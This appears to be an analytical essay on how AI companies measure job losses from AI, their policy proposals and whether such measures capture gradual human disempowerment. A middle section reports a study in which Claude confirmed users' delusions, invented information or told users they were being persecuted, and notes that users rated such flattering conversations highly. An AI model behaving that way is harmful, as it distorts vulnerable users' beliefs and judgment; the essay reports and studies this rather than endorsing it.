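Frazier argues in the National Law Review that AI changes too quickly for annual employer reports to keep up, and suggests that New York could get timelier information from the AI labs. A voluntary partnership would be faster, but it would leave the state dependent on whatever the labs chose to provide. A law could reduce this dependence by setting the data categories and publication dates, with the state's own economists checking the results.

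The federal bill would cover new hires as well as layoffs, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025). Certain large companies and federal agencies would report both to the Labor Department. The Senate sent the bill to committee on November 5, 2025, according to the official record of the U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). Three House members introduced a House version in June 2026.

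Because the bill includes federal agencies, Congress could use it to collect evidence about influence as well as employment. It could ask each agency which decisions required an employee's approval last year but no longer do. An agency would find this easier to answer than whether AI caused a layoff, because approval requirements are part of its own rules. The answers would show where the government had stopped requiring a person's approval, but not how carefully employees review the decisions they still approve.

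## What the companies propose to do with the findings

Reports from employers are useful as a warning only if somebody acts on them. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid for research into responses to job losses and advised governments on training, benefits and taxes. But governments can ignore the advice, and the companies' spending so far doesn't depend on what the data show.

### The Economic Futures Program

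Through the Economic Futures Program, Anthropic offered researchers grants of $10,000 to $50,000, $5,000 in Claude credits, and help analyzing Index data. Recipients had to share their findings within six months. That deadline suits a fast-changing subject but is too short to learn whether, say, a retraining course leads to a lasting job. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, reported that the company planned 20 to 50 grants, which would cost at most $2.5 million.

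The program also offered resources to independent research institutions and held two symposia for researchers and policymakers, in Washington in September 2025 and in London that November. Speakers had to propose policies that a government or organization could adopt within 18 months. With the London event, Anthropic extended the grants and credits to researchers in the UK and the EU and promised more detailed data on European use. The Index already showed national differences. Germans, for example, used Claude unusually often to calibrate and repair equipment.

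Anthropic's page for the program gives the terms of the grants but doesn't list the recipients or their findings. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes nine groups of policy ideas from symposium speakers, advisers and independent researchers, and mentions a further $10 million for the program. The company does not necessarily endorse the ideas.

Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass suggested paying employers $10,000 a year to create formal trainee positions, which would address the decline in junior hiring. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined a fund for workers displaced by automation that would start at about $700 million a year and grow or shrink with the pace of displacement. Few other ideas tie the size of the response to an economic indicator.

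Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood considered taxes for an economy similar to the one that Kulveit and colleagues fear. While people remain the main consumers, a government could tax the tokens that AI companies sell them. If AI systems became major consumers of resources, and human work and spending mattered less, a tax on computing power might be the only way to capture some of the gains. Anthropic said such taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue.

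### The research fund and Claude Corps

The $200 million that Anthropic committed in June 2026 pays for much larger projects. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says the company will mostly fund projects costing $5 million to $30 million, and none below $1 million, partly because it had found many small grants hard to manage. At those prices, the fund could pay for roughly 7 to 40 projects.

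One suggested project is a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands promising job programs to see whether they would work in a crisis. Others would pay people an income for long periods and record the effects on their work, families and civic participation. The agenda also includes workplace experiments that compare AI systems workers help design with systems managers impose. These experiments could provide direct evidence about influence, because they would vary how much say workers have and measure the effects.

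Anthropic wants researchers to publish results at milestones, because preliminary findings can be more useful than final ones that arrive late. Even so, a three-year trial will not guide the response to a change that takes only a year.

Claude Corps, the $150 million fellowship program, will train 1,000 fellows and place them at more than 400 nonprofits for a year, according to *Anthropic is committing $150 million to place AI fellows inside U.S. nonprofits* (Cabili, 2026). That comes to $150,000 per fellow. The program is for people early in their careers, the group whose hiring has weakened most, but 1,000 fellows is a small number compared with the roughly two million bachelor's degrees US universities award each year. It also introduces Claude to hundreds of organizations that may later become customers.

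DeVaan, who has studied donations by the ultra-rich, told Fortune (2026) that the public, not AI companies, should define what those companies owe society. DeVaan also wants governments to do their own research on AI's benefits and harms. Even well-chosen projects from Anthropic's fund can't meet that demand, because the company still decides which research to fund.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic organizes its advice to the US government by the level of unemployment.

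| Unemployment | Aim | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Prepare for disruption and give people a stake in AI's growth | Investment accounts for all, wage insurance, tax credits for retaining staff, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations, better job matching |
| About 10% | Support people while they look for new work | Longer unemployment insurance, help for hard-hit industries, payments to people without benefits, rules or incentives to slow displacement |
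| Above historical peaks | Replace lost wages for a large share of workers | Lasting income support and more public spending on work such as care and teaching; possibly new taxes, a basic income and public wealth funds |

Anthropic recommends the first-tier measures in almost any scenario, so they don't depend on a signal. The investment accounts have to start early to be worth much. At a 7 percent annual return, $1,000 grows to about $2,000 in ten years but to only $1,070 in one. Wage insurance helps people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. If it covered half the difference, a clerk whose pay fell from $4,000 to $3,000 a month would receive $500 a month.

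Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. Wage insurance increased employment in a US study, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Training tied to particular employers has raised incomes considerably, while traditional government retraining has a mixed record. Tax credits for keeping staff can preserve jobs but also prop up unproductive firms.

In the second tier, Anthropic would support rules or incentives to manage how quickly firms displace workers. These would act on the competitive pressure that makes employers switch to AI, while most of the other measures help people after they have lost their jobs. Anthropic says the rules would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. But it gives no details of the rules, and many employers would already have reorganized around AI by the time unemployment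 reached 10 percent.

The unemployment rate also does not show at first whether a shock is temporary, so a government that saw 10 percent unemployment would have to choose its response before it knew whether the disruption would last. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a short disruption could make a lasting one worse by tying people's income more closely to having a job.

Anthropic doesn't specify an unemployment rate for the third tier. Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?* takes this tier to mean about 25 percent, roughly the level of the Great Depression. The highest monthly rate since the modern survey began in the 1940s was just under 15 percent, in April 2020. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent in 2030, which would still be in the second tier. Most of the new ways of sharing AI profits are in the third tier,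 so they wouldn't apply even though the labor share would have fallen from about 60 to 45 percent. A separate trigger based on the labor share would let them take effect in such a case.

Most of the framework concerns money, which Anthropic describes as the easier problem to address. In the accompanying essay, Amodei writes that people's need for meaning, purpose and agency ultimately matters more than their income, but that policy cannot address that need directly and can only buy time. This helps explain why no tier depends on a measure of influence, although state payments may change how much power citizens have over the state.

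### OpenAI's training programs

OpenAI's *AI at Work* (2025), its Workforce Blueprint, mainly proposes training. In the foreword, Chatterji cites the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and warns that entry-level jobs could move out of reach for many graduates. He writes that the response should begin with faster AI education. OpenAI asks governments to fund AI training in small businesses and proposes regional "AI Talent Hubs" to match courses to local employers' needs. It is also building a Jobs Platform to connect employers with people who have AI skills.

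OpenAI has committed to certifying 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030 and launched the first courses in December 2025. By September 2026, its free Academy had hosted more than 250 events and more than 4 million people had engaged with its content, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026). In November, OpenAI gave £1 million to the King's Trust, a British youth charity, to help up to 25,000 young people build AI skills, which is £40 per person if the program reaches all of them.

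These numbers measure how many people the training reaches, not whether it helps them find work. If employers need fewer beginners because agents do the simpler tasks, a certificate may affect who gets the remaining jobs more than it affects the number of jobs. Training could still create jobs if it made beginners productive enough that employers wanted more of them. OpenAI could test whether the training helps people find work by offering places on an oversubscribed course by lottery and comparing the later employment of applicants who won a place and those who didn't. The company also benefits from the courses, since people can prepare for the certificate inside ChatGPT.

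### OpenAI's policy ideas

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) goes well beyond training. Its proposals include a national fund that would give every citizen a share in AI's growth, a shift of taxes toward capital, and shorter hours or better pay when AI raises productivity. Some concern influence directly, such as a formal say for workers in how employers use AI, legal limits on how governments use it, and a structured way for the public to take part in designing AI systems. On influence, OpenAI's list is broader than Anthropic's framework but much less detailed.

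OpenAI also proposes safety nets that expand automatically when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds". People would then receive more cash, training or wage insurance. The summary doesn't specify what the thresholds would measure, how high they would be or who would set them.

The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, objects to the plan for temporary help with displacement in particular industries. Its *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compares the plan to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct US program whose strict eligibility rules limited who could get help. At the mill that lost its largest customer while an AI agent took over order entry, clerks might have to prove that AI had cost them their jobs, which even their managers may not know. A trigger based on general unemployment would not require that proof.

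Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that some of the ideas in the company's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) would be good and some bad, and that the company wanted to put them into the conversation. The paper invites outsiders to develop the ideas further and offers research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. By June 9, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing possible recipients.

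The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has pledged $250 million for independent measurement and forecasting, support for workers and communities, and work on sharing the economic gains, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers*.

### Who would declare that a threshold had been reached

US unemployment insurance already has an automatic trigger. Under the Extended Benefits program of 1970, people can receive benefits for longer when unemployment in their state is high. The law specifies the unemployment measure, the threshold and the extra benefits, so nobody has to decide during a crisis whether to act. But Anthropic notes that the triggers can activate late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. The company suggests making the extension automatic and uniform across states.

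Most of the other measures have no such mechanism. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the unemployment rate each month, and Anthropic's proposed government unit would interpret it and flag early signals. Congress would then have to pass and fund the measures, and federal or state agencies would have to carry them out. Anthropic doesn't say who would declare that a tier had begun or how many months unemployment would have to stay at 10 percent.

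It is also unclear whether AI would have to cause the unemployment that triggers a response. Anthropic wants responses to match the severity of disruption from AI, but its main trigger counts all unemployment, whatever the cause. US unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI. Longer unemployment benefits were still useful then, but rules to slow the adoption of AI would not have helped.

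The companies would be poor judges of when to act. In June 2025, when Amodei was warning of large losses of entry-level jobs, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the company had seen no evidence that businesses were replacing such jobs wholesale, according to Albergotti.

### What binds the companies

Neither company has promised any specific action once a threshold is reached. Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but names no amount. Its firmest commitments are the $350 million and a promise to state its proposals, fund research on whether they work and revise them. OpenAI's clearest target is the 10 million certificates. All of these commitments are voluntary, and a company that fell short would mainly risk embarrassment.

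Anthropic acknowledges that voluntary action cannot replace rules that hold all companies to the same standard. Its argument about competition explains why it would not slow its sales alone, but it could still make cheaper promises. For example, it could promise to pay a fixed share of revenue into a public fund whenever unemployment exceeded 10 percent, or to release detailed data within a week of a sudden rise in automation. Outsiders could check whether it kept either promise.

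A company's political spending may also matter more than its published advice. Quartz's *OpenAI's policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers* quotes Jeremy Slevin, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, who responded to OpenAI's ideas by calling for an end to spending against candidates who run on such policies. The article discusses Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. A company that recommends higher taxes on capital would be more convincing if its leaders also backed politicians who would vote for those taxes.

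### If exposure jumps while unemployment stays at 4 percent

Suppose the average occupation's observed exposure rises from 8 to 20 percent within a year, while unemployment stays at 4 percent. Suppose also that Anthropic's economists have checked that the rise doesn't come from a new classifier or a change in the mix of products.

The jump would not trigger any of Anthropic's tiers. Anthropic would still consider the measures for 5 percent unemployment worth adopting, as it did before the jump. Reaching the second tier would take about 10 million more unemployed people (6 percent of a labor force of 170 million). OpenAI's safety nets might expand, depending on their thresholds, which could be based on exposure, unemployment or something else. Both companies' training programs would continue as before.

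Anthropic wants to open its investment accounts early to workers in the occupations most exposed to displacement. If Congress adopted this plan and used observed exposure to define the group, more people might qualify after the jump in the new figures.

An average of 4 percent can also hide severe losses. If unemployment rose from 4 to 20 percent in an occupation with 1 percent of the labor force, the national rate would rise by only 0.16 points. Anthropic wants to use its research fund to study benefit extensions with separate triggers for each industry or occupation, which could help workers in such an occupation. The extensions would still not help graduates who never got into it. Anthropic's proposed payments for people who cannot find a first job would help them, but those payments belong to the second tier. Young people, who have the clearest losses so far, would have to wait until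 national unemployment had more than doubled.

There are good reasons not to base benefits on exposure alone. People may be using AI to do more work without anyone losing a job, and most of the US jobs that researchers once considered vulnerable to offshoring kept growing. But a jump in exposure could trigger cheaper steps. The government unit could request payroll records for the affected occupations, and states could test whether their benefit systems could handle a surge in claims. Extra support would then begin if hiring or pay fell. Officials could also ask employers in those occupations which decisions still need a person's approval, since people can lose their role in approving decisions while unemployment stays at 4 percent.

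## Whether job measures capture the loss of human influence

A list of the decisions that still need a person's approval would show more about human influence than the unemployment rate does. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues proposed similar indicators for the economy, culture and the state. The companies' data cover some of these roughly and others not at all.

### The proposed indicators

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital. National accounts don't make this distinction. If an agent takes over a clerk's work, the accounts record lower wages and higher profits, but profits could also rise because of a new warehouse or a price increase. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision.

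Their cultural indicators include the share of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI, and people's dependence on AI for emotional and social needs. For the state, they propose tracking AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security, and whether elections and other democratic means still affect outcomes. They would also track how complex legislation is, because voters cannot judge a law that only AI can follow. They also propose studying how the economy, culture and the state affect one another, such as whether companies that grow rich through AI gain more influence over policy.

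In the table, "by proxy" means that a company has published a figure that would probably change along with the indicator.

| Proposed indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | By proxy | Not at all | Observed exposure |
| Major corporate decisions made by AI | By proxy | By proxy | People's share of planning decisions in Claude Code; ChatGPT messages that ask for advice |
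| Unsupervised AI spending | By proxy | Not at all | Agents' actions with no sign of a person |
| Widely consumed content made by AI | By proxy | By proxy | What Claude produces, by type; ChatGPT messages that ask for a product |
| Emotional and social dependence on AI | Directly, for its own users | Directly, for its own users | Rates of attachment and reliance |
| AI's role in law, policymaking and security | By proxy | Not at all | Claude chats about law and government |
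| Complexity of legislation | Not at all | Not at all | None |
| Whether democratic means still affect outcomes | Not at all | Not at all | None |
| How losses spread between systems | Not at all | Not at all | None |

OpenAI's proxies are the weakest, because "asking" and "doing" are broad categories. Anthropic's are more specific but don't measure how much is at stake. In its study of agents, opening a file counted as much as paying an invoice. A measure of unsupervised spending would need the amounts spent, which banks and card networks are more likely to have. Similarly, Anthropic can count the articles Claude writes but not how many people read them.

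Usage logs could not supply the data for the last three rows, so some of the gaps are for other institutions to fill. Political scientists, for example, already study whether voters get their way by comparing public opinion with the laws that legislatures later pass, and they don't need an AI company's data to do it.

### How conversations with Claude can weaken judgment

Anthropic's figures on dependence come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study outside its economic program that looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both this study and the gradual disempowerment paper. Unlike Anthropic's economic reports, the study discusses how such distortion relates to gradual disempowerment.

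Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Claude might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or lead them to rank economic needs above nature even though they care more about nature. Or the person might understand the facts and their own values but, for lack of time, submit a public comment written by Claude that misstates their position.

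Chat logs rarely show what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. A doctor also has this potential, because doctors control prescriptions and shape how patients understand their illnesses. Whether a patient loses anything depends on how the doctor uses that power.

The sample consists of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model first removed those where the question was unlikely to arise, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The last column of the table is calculated from Sharma and colleagues' count of conversations in the top two levels.

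| Potential for | A severe case | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 210 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 190 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions in different parts of life to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 110 |

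Handing over actions is the rarest of the three at the severe level but the most common when moderate cases are included. In a moderate case, the user regularly leaves isolated but significant decisions to Claude. This is much more like ordinary delegation at work than a delusion is, and it may matter more for human influence even though each case is less alarming.

In some severe cases, Claude told users that family members or intelligence services were persecuting them, and treated technical glitches as proof. In others, users asked Claude what to write to a partner, sent the text word for word and came back for the next message. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations (about 720 in the sample), and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent (about 270). The true numbers are probably higher,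 because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude.

Users usually took an active part by asking for verdicts and scripts, and Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up control while Claude went along with it. The potential for disempowerment appeared most often in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at 8 to 10 percent, compared with about 3 percent for law and government and about 1 percent for business and finance. A tracker that covered only work would miss the conversations where the problem is most common.

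### How far to trust these rates

Over 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but this is a loose standard. On a four-level scale, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise.

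Anthropic keeps ordinary chats only for a limited period, so their trend over time comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It rose even within the most affected topics, so a shift toward personal topics cannot explain all of the increase. But as models improved, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about simple mistakes, which would make other kinds of conversation a larger share of the sample.

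The user ratings may be the most useful result for anyone designing a warning system. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but it stayed high among those who had adopted false beliefs. Satisfaction scores could therefore rise while people's judgment got worse.

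### Individual judgment and collective influence

Situational disempowerment does not measure how much power a person has. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values counts as empowered in this sense. A whole population with perfectly honest AI assistants would also count as empowered, even if its people had no jobs and the governments they elected ignored them. These people would understand that they had lost influence, and *Who's in Charge?* would find no situational disempowerment in their conversations.

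Someone who lets Claude script every message to a former partner may have lost control of an important part of their life, even though their employer still needs their work and the state still needs their taxes. Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering, however. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. It may be disempowering for a society, because a country where nobody can do a job without AI is less able to take that job back from AI.

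Many small losses of judgment can add up to a loss of collective influence if they all go the same way. Suppose an election would end 51 to 49. A tenth of voters ask the same model about the candidates, and its answers move one in ten of them from the leader to the other side. That changes the minds of 1 percent of voters, and the result is a tie. If the voters had used different models that pushed them in different directions, the effects would largely have canceled out. Sharma and colleagues report how often Claude might distort judgments, but not whether the distortions lean the same way.

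Another proposed link is through work. Before AI agents replace people outright, people who work with AI will compete against people who work without it. If those using AI are more productive but substitute its judgment for their own, important work will increasingly reflect values that none of the workers chose. This could happen without a fall in employment. The study cannot test the idea because it covers only the consumer product and removes most technical conversations before rating them. For example, its data would not include a company's agent that approved loans through the API.

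### Other attempts to measure disempowerment

Some researchers test the models instead of observing users. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measures how well AI assistants support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future through action. It found low to moderate support overall, with large differences between developers, and suggests that training models to follow instructions may conflict with supporting agency. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. On 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, choosing the highest-scored answers did not much change how often such answers occurred. Such tests can compare models before release, but they cannot show how much people rely on those models afterward.

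Usage data can capture the loss of human influence. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups write their own questions for the tool that sorts conversations with Claude. This was a limited exception to the company's control over its categories, since the groups saw only summaries. One of them, the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted.

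The most important figure for human influence is the share of conversations that were both consequential and not directed by the user. These two results barely narrow it down. If slightly more than half of conversations were consequential and slightly more than a quarter lacked human direction, the share that were both could be anywhere from almost none to about a quarter. Publishing this figure regularly would probably improve on any of the proxies for corporate decisions, provided it also covered business use.

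Companies that use AI could also describe the loss of human influence. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, has a category for the loss of human agency, which includes people delegating key decisions to AI. One example is Salesforce's warning that its AI could send emails a sales manager had not reviewed or approved. This shows that some companies recognize the risk, but to measure it they would also have to report how many such emails their AI sent.

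*The Agentic Economy* (2026) combines figures on investment, firms' use of AI, robots, electricity demand and employment projections, and concludes that no single indicator can capture the growing role of AI agents in an economy. These figures describe how much AI there is and where, so even if they doubled, they would not show whether people still direct it. Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview about an initiative for a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people are losing. Anyone building such an index would have to decide how much weight to give a lost vote relative to a lost job, a choice that data cannot settle.

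### The argument that tracking jobs narrows the response

The worry about the companies' focus on jobs can be put as an argument with two premises and two conclusions:

1. The companies' trackers mainly observe work.
2. Governments and companies respond mainly to what somebody tracks.
3. Losses of influence outside work therefore go unnoticed, or get no response.
4. The losses that do get a response look like lost wages, so the remedy is replacement income.

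The first premise holds for the companies' economic programs but not for all their research. Many chats are personal, and *Who's in Charge?* shows that Anthropic can examine them for more than their topic. The companies could use their classifiers to look for a loss of influence. But Anthropic's economic policy framework, published five months after that study, still ties its measures to unemployment, so a lack of data was not the only obstacle.

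*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) supports the second premise with a scenario set around 2049. In it, governments turn to emergency relief whenever an industry visibly collapses, while people's role in the economy keeps slowly shrinking. A scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but the layoff-reporting laws in New York and California fit the pattern, since layoffs are easier to count than jobs that nobody filled.

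Lawmakers sometimes act without statistics. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. Legislators had no time series on automated decisions when they adopted it. They acted because they thought people deserved a human decision-maker. Lawmakers' reliance on statistics is better understood as a tendency, probably strongest when a response costs a lot of money and officials must justify it with numbers.

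Some of OpenAI's policy ideas also go beyond replacement income and directly address human influence, but they have no thresholds or budgets, whereas both companies have detailed plans for training and benefits. Trackers therefore don't make other responses impossible, though the argument convincingly explains why those responses are less developed.

### Shifted burdens

Replacement income could even make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when people lose power in one domain, the burden of protecting them shifts to another. If the state makes up for lost wages, people depend on it for their living at a time when it depends less on them.

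In a hypothetical country, 100 workers each pay $10,000 a year in taxes and companies pay another $200,000, so workers provide 83 percent of the state's $1.2 million. AI then replaces 60 of the workers, and the state pays each of them $20,000 a year, which raises its budget to $2.4 million. The remaining 40 workers pay $400,000, or 17 percent, and the rest must come from the companies that own the AI. The former workers may live well, but a government that upset those companies would endanger its budget, including the payments to former workers.

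*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to states that depend on oil revenue, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and argues that they have little incentive to look after their people. It describes most of their citizens as desperately poor, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two countries illustrate the danger better, because the state provides jobs and benefits but citizens have little say over who governs. The paper concludes that countries should tax AI early, before governments lose the incentive to do so. This makes sense, but a tax alone would make governments depend on AI revenue as those states depend on oil.

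The form of the payment can reduce the dependence somewhat. A person who owns shares can sell them without asking an official, whereas a government can stop paying a monthly benefit. A government can also cut a payment that people regard as their own. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half. The cut became a major issue in the next election for governor, so Alaskans still had some power over the state they depended on. Replacement income is safest where voters can already punish a government that withdraws it.

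### Labor as an upstream signal

The best defense of job measures relies on the same theory as the worry about them, which is that institutions serve people because they need people's work. If that is right, demand for work will fall before the political and cultural losses occur, and job measures track their cause. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud describes liberal democracy as a historical aberration that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. On this view, officials who want to know whether democracy will still be safe in 20 years should look at current hiring.

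This reply is strong because it explains how a narrow measure could still give a broad warning, so companies wouldn't have to measure everything at once. But it works only if people lose economic influence first, and *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural influence goes first. It argues that culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state, so AI that distorts culture leads to worse politics, then to worse regulation and faster adoption of AI. Its main evidence is social media, whose recommendation algorithms, it argues, radicalized politics within a decade. How much of that the algorithms caused is still disputed, but they certainly changed public debate without first causing mass unemployment.

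Some jobs give people more influence than others. A government that wants to ignore its citizens needs soldiers and police who will obey it, and their ability to refuse is an old protection against tyranny. The United States has about 1.3 million soldiers on active duty. If AI replaced all of them and none found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by less than one percentage point in a labor force of 170 million, which is less than in a mild recession. But the state would have lost one of its main reasons to keep the population's consent.

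Retired people earn no wages, but they vote in large numbers and governments protect their pensions, so individuals can keep their influence without working. The theory concerns whether the state needs its population as a whole, and pensioners live among workers whom it does need, so their case doesn't refute it. But it suggests that voting rights and habits can outlast economic need for some time. If so, job losses could come decades before the loss of political influence, which would make them a useful warning but would not show when that loss will come.

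### Full employment with decisions left to AI

The two arguments lead to different advice about a country where nearly everyone has a job but AI makes most of the decisions. Suppose unemployment is 4 percent and wages are rising. People build houses, care for the old and meet clients, while AI systems plan the work. An official in the housing ministry receives 200 AI recommendations a day on who should get a public apartment, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. The official accepts nearly all of them. Ministers still sign the budget, but their staff could not write a different one.

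*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats it as a serious possibility that people could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over civilization's direction. In that case, unemployment, hiring and the labor share would all look healthy. Anthropic's usage data might show heavy delegation to AI, but its policy tiers would give no reason to act. The argument that economic tracking treats structural risk too narrowly is right in this case, because a system built on job measures would miss the change completely.

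The upstream theory is still useful here because the country's institutions need its workers, who could strike until the ministry agreed to review its housing decisions properly. The workers have lost much of their explicit control, but they still have the leverage behind implicit alignment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. The ministry could test whether this means remains by having officials decide a week's applications without AI once a year. If they could no longer do it, the ministry might agree to the strikers' demand but have nobody able to carry it out.

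In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged separately how much work an AI agent should do, how closely people should stay involved and who should have authority over important decisions. People therefore seem able to tell these matters apart when asked. A labor survey could ask workers the same questions about their own jobs. Adding the questions to an existing monthly survey would be much cheaper than building a new index, though the answers would have the same weaknesses as other self-reports.

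### High unemployment with strong democratic control

Now suppose 18 percent of workers are unemployed, but democracy works well. Voters have elected a parliament that taxes AI companies heavily and pays everyone a decent income. Officials must give reasons for their decisions in their own words. When a citizens' panel rejected an AI system for parole hearings, the government withdrew it, even though it cost less than judges.

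Every job measure would signal a problem, and Anthropic's third tier would apply. The measures would correctly indicate hardship, and replacement income would be a large part of the right response. But the signal seems false if it is taken as a warning of disempowerment, since people are still making the decisions that matter to them and winning against powerful companies.

Someone who regards labor as the upstream signal would reply that the alarm is early rather than false. In the example of the 100 workers, the state's budget now depends on a few companies, and the next parliament may be less willing to confront them. Norway offers some hope because it has remained a strong democracy while earning large sums from oil for decades. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so the state has always needed them, and no modern democracy has yet had to survive without needing most of its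 people's work.

Only later events could settle the disagreement. If parliament continued to pass laws that the AI companies opposed, democratic control would be stronger than the theory predicts. If taxes on those companies began to fall even though most voters wanted to keep them unchanged, the job figures would have been an accurate early warning. An observer would need political records as well as employment data to tell which had happened.

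The cases also differ in how much harm a mistake would do. If a government wrongly takes mass unemployment for a loss of influence, it will still help people who need money. But if it takes full employment as proof that people are in charge, it may do nothing while its own officials forget how to make decisions. Adding a measure of decision-making therefore seems more urgent than refining the measures of jobs.

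### Critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis

All of this matters less if gradual disempowerment is unlikely. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as rough notes, that the economic part of the theory is unconvincing. He says people will lose their wages, but some will still own the companies, data centers and land. All income will go to these owners unless AI systems earn some themselves, and governments can tax whatever the systems earn. People with money will also remain the main customers for culture, so they can refuse content that harms them.

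Davidson accepts that states may stop serving citizens whose work they no longer need, but he doubts that everyone, including presidents and the heads of AI companies, would lose power. He argues that these leaders would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that all humans losing power, even with AI that does what its designers want, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

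Whether people lose influence to AI or to a few owners affects what to measure, though the difference may not be very important to most people. If Davidson is right, a tracker should follow who owns AI companies and who can overrule them. Job measures would then be too narrow in another way, since they show workers losing income without showing who gains it.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might make decisions that serve them better. On this view, the housing official who accepts nearly every recommendation may be doing the right thing. This is a fair challenge to any indicator that treats a rise in AI decisions as a loss. But someone still has to be able to check whether the decisions are good and change the system if they are not, so the indicator should measure both how often people leave decisions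 to the AI and whether they can overrule it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' theory leaves out resistance. In their account, each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, and society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people notice what is happening, organize and fight back, and that this can slow or reverse the trend. Fear of AI may even cause a major social conflict before the technology reaches the level people fear. The history of technology supports this criticism, but it shows only that the outcome is open, not that resistance will succeed.

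For critics who expect people to respond in time, a focus on jobs may have about the right scope. Unemployment is visible and unpopular, and it gives voters a reason to organize. Governments know how to respond to it, and if they do so early, the later stages of gradual disempowerment may never come. Davidson similarly suggests that society can deal with the problems as they emerge, because by then it will have more knowledge and better AI. On this view, resources now used to measure remote dangers might do more good helping young people who cannot find a first job.

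This is a reasonable view of priorities, but it depends on people noticing the problems, and Davidson himself describes how they might not. In the most plausible version of the theory he can construct, companies sell AI that flatters its users, and most people come to prefer systems that play down what they are losing. The approval ratings in *Who's in Charge?* are a small piece of evidence for that step. Jedlička's resistance also depends on people having a specific grievance, such as a mass layoff by a known employer on a known date. They have nothing like that to protest against when an official gradually stops reading the recommendations.
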